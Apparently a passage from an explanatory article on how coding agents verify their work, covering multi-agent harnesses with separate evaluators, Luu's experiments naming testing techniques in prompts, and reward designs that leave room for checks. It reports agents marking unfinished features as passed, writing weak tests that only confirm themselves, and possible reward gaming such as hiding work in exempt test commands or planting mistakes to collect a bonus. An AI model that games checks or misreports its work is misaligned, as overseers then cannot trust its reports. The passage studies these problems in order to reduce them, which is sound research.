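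Every later session starts with an empty context. The agent reads the progress notes, makes sure the program still starts, and picks one feature that hasn't passed. It builds the feature and tries it in a real browser. It should change the feature's flag only if the test succeeds, and new sessions continue until every feature has passed. Keeping the features in a file also guards against forgetting, because compaction can't remove an unfinished one. But the agent sets the flag itself, so it could still mark a feature as passed when the feature doesn't work.

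A newer 2026 version gives the testing to a separate agent. A planner expands the request, a generator builds the program and an evaluator tests it. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on the criteria for calling it done, and one stage had 27. The evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would, and sends the work back if it falls short.

Anthropic gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game, although a wall blocked part of the level. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200, over 20 times as much as the single agent. The comparison used only one run of each, and the planner had expanded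 the request into 16 features, so the evaluator may account for only part of the improvement.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator tested the program only after it was built. In one run, which produced a music program in about four hours and cost $124, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing. But because it couldn't hear, it could check only whether the controls worked, not how the music sounded.

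Anthropic found that the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the model already handled reliably alone. This agrees with the checking condition, because a check saves little when errors are rare. Early evaluators also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs, and they graded reasonably only after several rounds of prompt changes.

Few of the claims about these harnesses are backed by figures, and the costs and durations come from single runs. The only figure for separate grading is in Osmani (2026), *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. In Anthropic's internal tests on producing structured files, a separate grader raised success by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Osmani gives neither the average gain nor the cost. The claim that a separate evaluator is easier to make strict than an agent judging its own work is based on experience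 with particular projects. So is Osmani's warning that slow tests lead agents to test less often and that unreliable tests lead them to rerun the tests instead of fixing the code.

Developers can also leave a fix in the harness after the problem has gone. When Anthropic moved to Opus 4.5, it dropped the fresh sessions that Sonnet 4.5 had needed. In the talk, though, Prabaker said that Opus 4.5 tended to wrap up early and that this tendency disappeared with Opus 4.6, which is closer to Greenblatt's experience. Since colleagues can disagree about which model had the problem, a developer should probably remove one part of the harness at a time and see what changes, as Anthropic did with the 2026 version.

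### Naming a testing technique

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Luu (2026), in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for Zstd, a data compression format. Luu tested 26 prompts and four longer sets of instructions called skills. One prompt gave only the task. Others added an instruction such as "Use test-driven development", which means writing tests before the code, or named a testing tool. Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

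No version did much better than the rest, and the prompt with no advice about testing did well above average. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, scored slightly higher than the plain prompt even though the agents behaved the same way. This suggests that small differences between prompts are due to chance. If half the runs passed, two prompts with 80 runs each would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

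The agents usually followed the wording of the instruction without getting much from the technique. Many wrote their ordinary tests inside the named tool. One part of Zstd splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams, so the test couldn't reveal streams in the wrong order. Some agents that had tools for mathematical proof proved statements that repeated their own assumptions. At the higher effort level, agents generally got their own tests to pass, but the tests were too weak to provide much evidence that the program worked.

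Extra testing didn't solve this. Agents told to use test-driven development wrote about twice as many tests and still did worse than average. The official skill for one testing tool raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher level without making the programs more correct. Agents told to review their finished code almost always reported a problem and changed something, but overall they did about as well as agents with the plain prompt. The agents seem to have struggled mainly to choose informative tests, which a brevity habit wouldn't explain.

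Tests aimed at likely mistakes gave better results. Most agents told to try random inputs used meaningless data that the program rejected at once. Agents generated random inputs with a realistic structure in only 10 of 160 runs, and half of those runs found real bugs. Luu's skill, written in a couple of minutes, told agents to list likely mistakes first and then choose tests on which a correct program and an incorrect one would give different results. It scored highest of 30 versions, but the top score among that many is probably partly luck. The agents also almost never followed its advice to recheck the results in a fresh context.

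The comparison covers one model and mainly one task, though Luu found similar results in 40 runs per prompt on IMAP, an email protocol. In both cases the agents had a detailed public specification, and on Zstd they wrote tests without being told to. The results don't contradict the experiments in which a simple request to verify raised scores, because those agents may have been skipping checks they knew how to do. An instruction can prompt an agent to run such a check, but naming an unfamiliar technique is a poor way to teach it. An instruction also leaves the underlying habit in place for the next prompt.

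### Rewards that leave room for checks

Developers who train their own models can change the brevity habit itself. They could apply a length penalty only to successful attempts, exempt checks from it, or reward the agent for providing evidence.

The earlier one-step task, with its 1% chance of error and penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, shows how these rewards differ. The useful check is the earlier one, which catches four errors in five, and the useless check takes just as many tokens but catches none. These are the expected rewards, using the same invented numbers:

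| Reward | No check | Useful check | Useless check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty after success | 0.941 | 0.933 | 0.926 |
| Same penalty, but checks are free | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| Same penalty, plus 0.02 for running any check | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.946 |

Applying the penalty only after success avoids rewarding the agent for giving up, though it doesn't make the check worthwhile here. Suppose a harder task takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time. Trying earns an average reward of 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10, compared with zero for quitting. If failed attempts were penalized too, the average would be 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.30, and the agent would do better to quit at once.

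FrogNano and ARBITER both used this kind of penalty, and ARBITER still seems to have lost some useful testing when its penalty stayed on throughout training.

Exempting checks from the penalty fixes the incentive in this example, but none of the training experiments described so far tried this directly. FrogNano's penalty ignored test output, and the penalty on long turns in Penaloza and colleagues' appendix did not apply to short checks, but neither project measured how this affected checking. The training program would also have to recognise which commands are checks. If every command labelled as a test were exempt, an agent could do ordinary work inside such a command, or rerun a passing test, without penalty. Limiting the number of exempt tokens would reduce this problem but not remove it.

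Rewarding every check is worse, because a useless check then gets more reward than no check. Rewarding only evidence avoids that problem and has the best experimental support. ARBITER became much better at exposing bugs when training rewarded it for inputs that made faulty programs fail, but it almost stopped testing when training rewarded only the right verdict.

But ARBITER judged programs that it hadn't written. In the one-step example, an agent would catch its own error in only 0.8% of attempts, so the bonus for each catch would have to be about 0.92 to make the check worthwhile, almost as much as the reward for the task itself. With a bonus that large, the agent could earn more by deliberately making a mistake and catching it. Researchers could instead plant the errors, or train the agent on other people's work as ARBITER's developers did. They would then need to find out whether an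 agent that learns to test other people's programs also tests its own.
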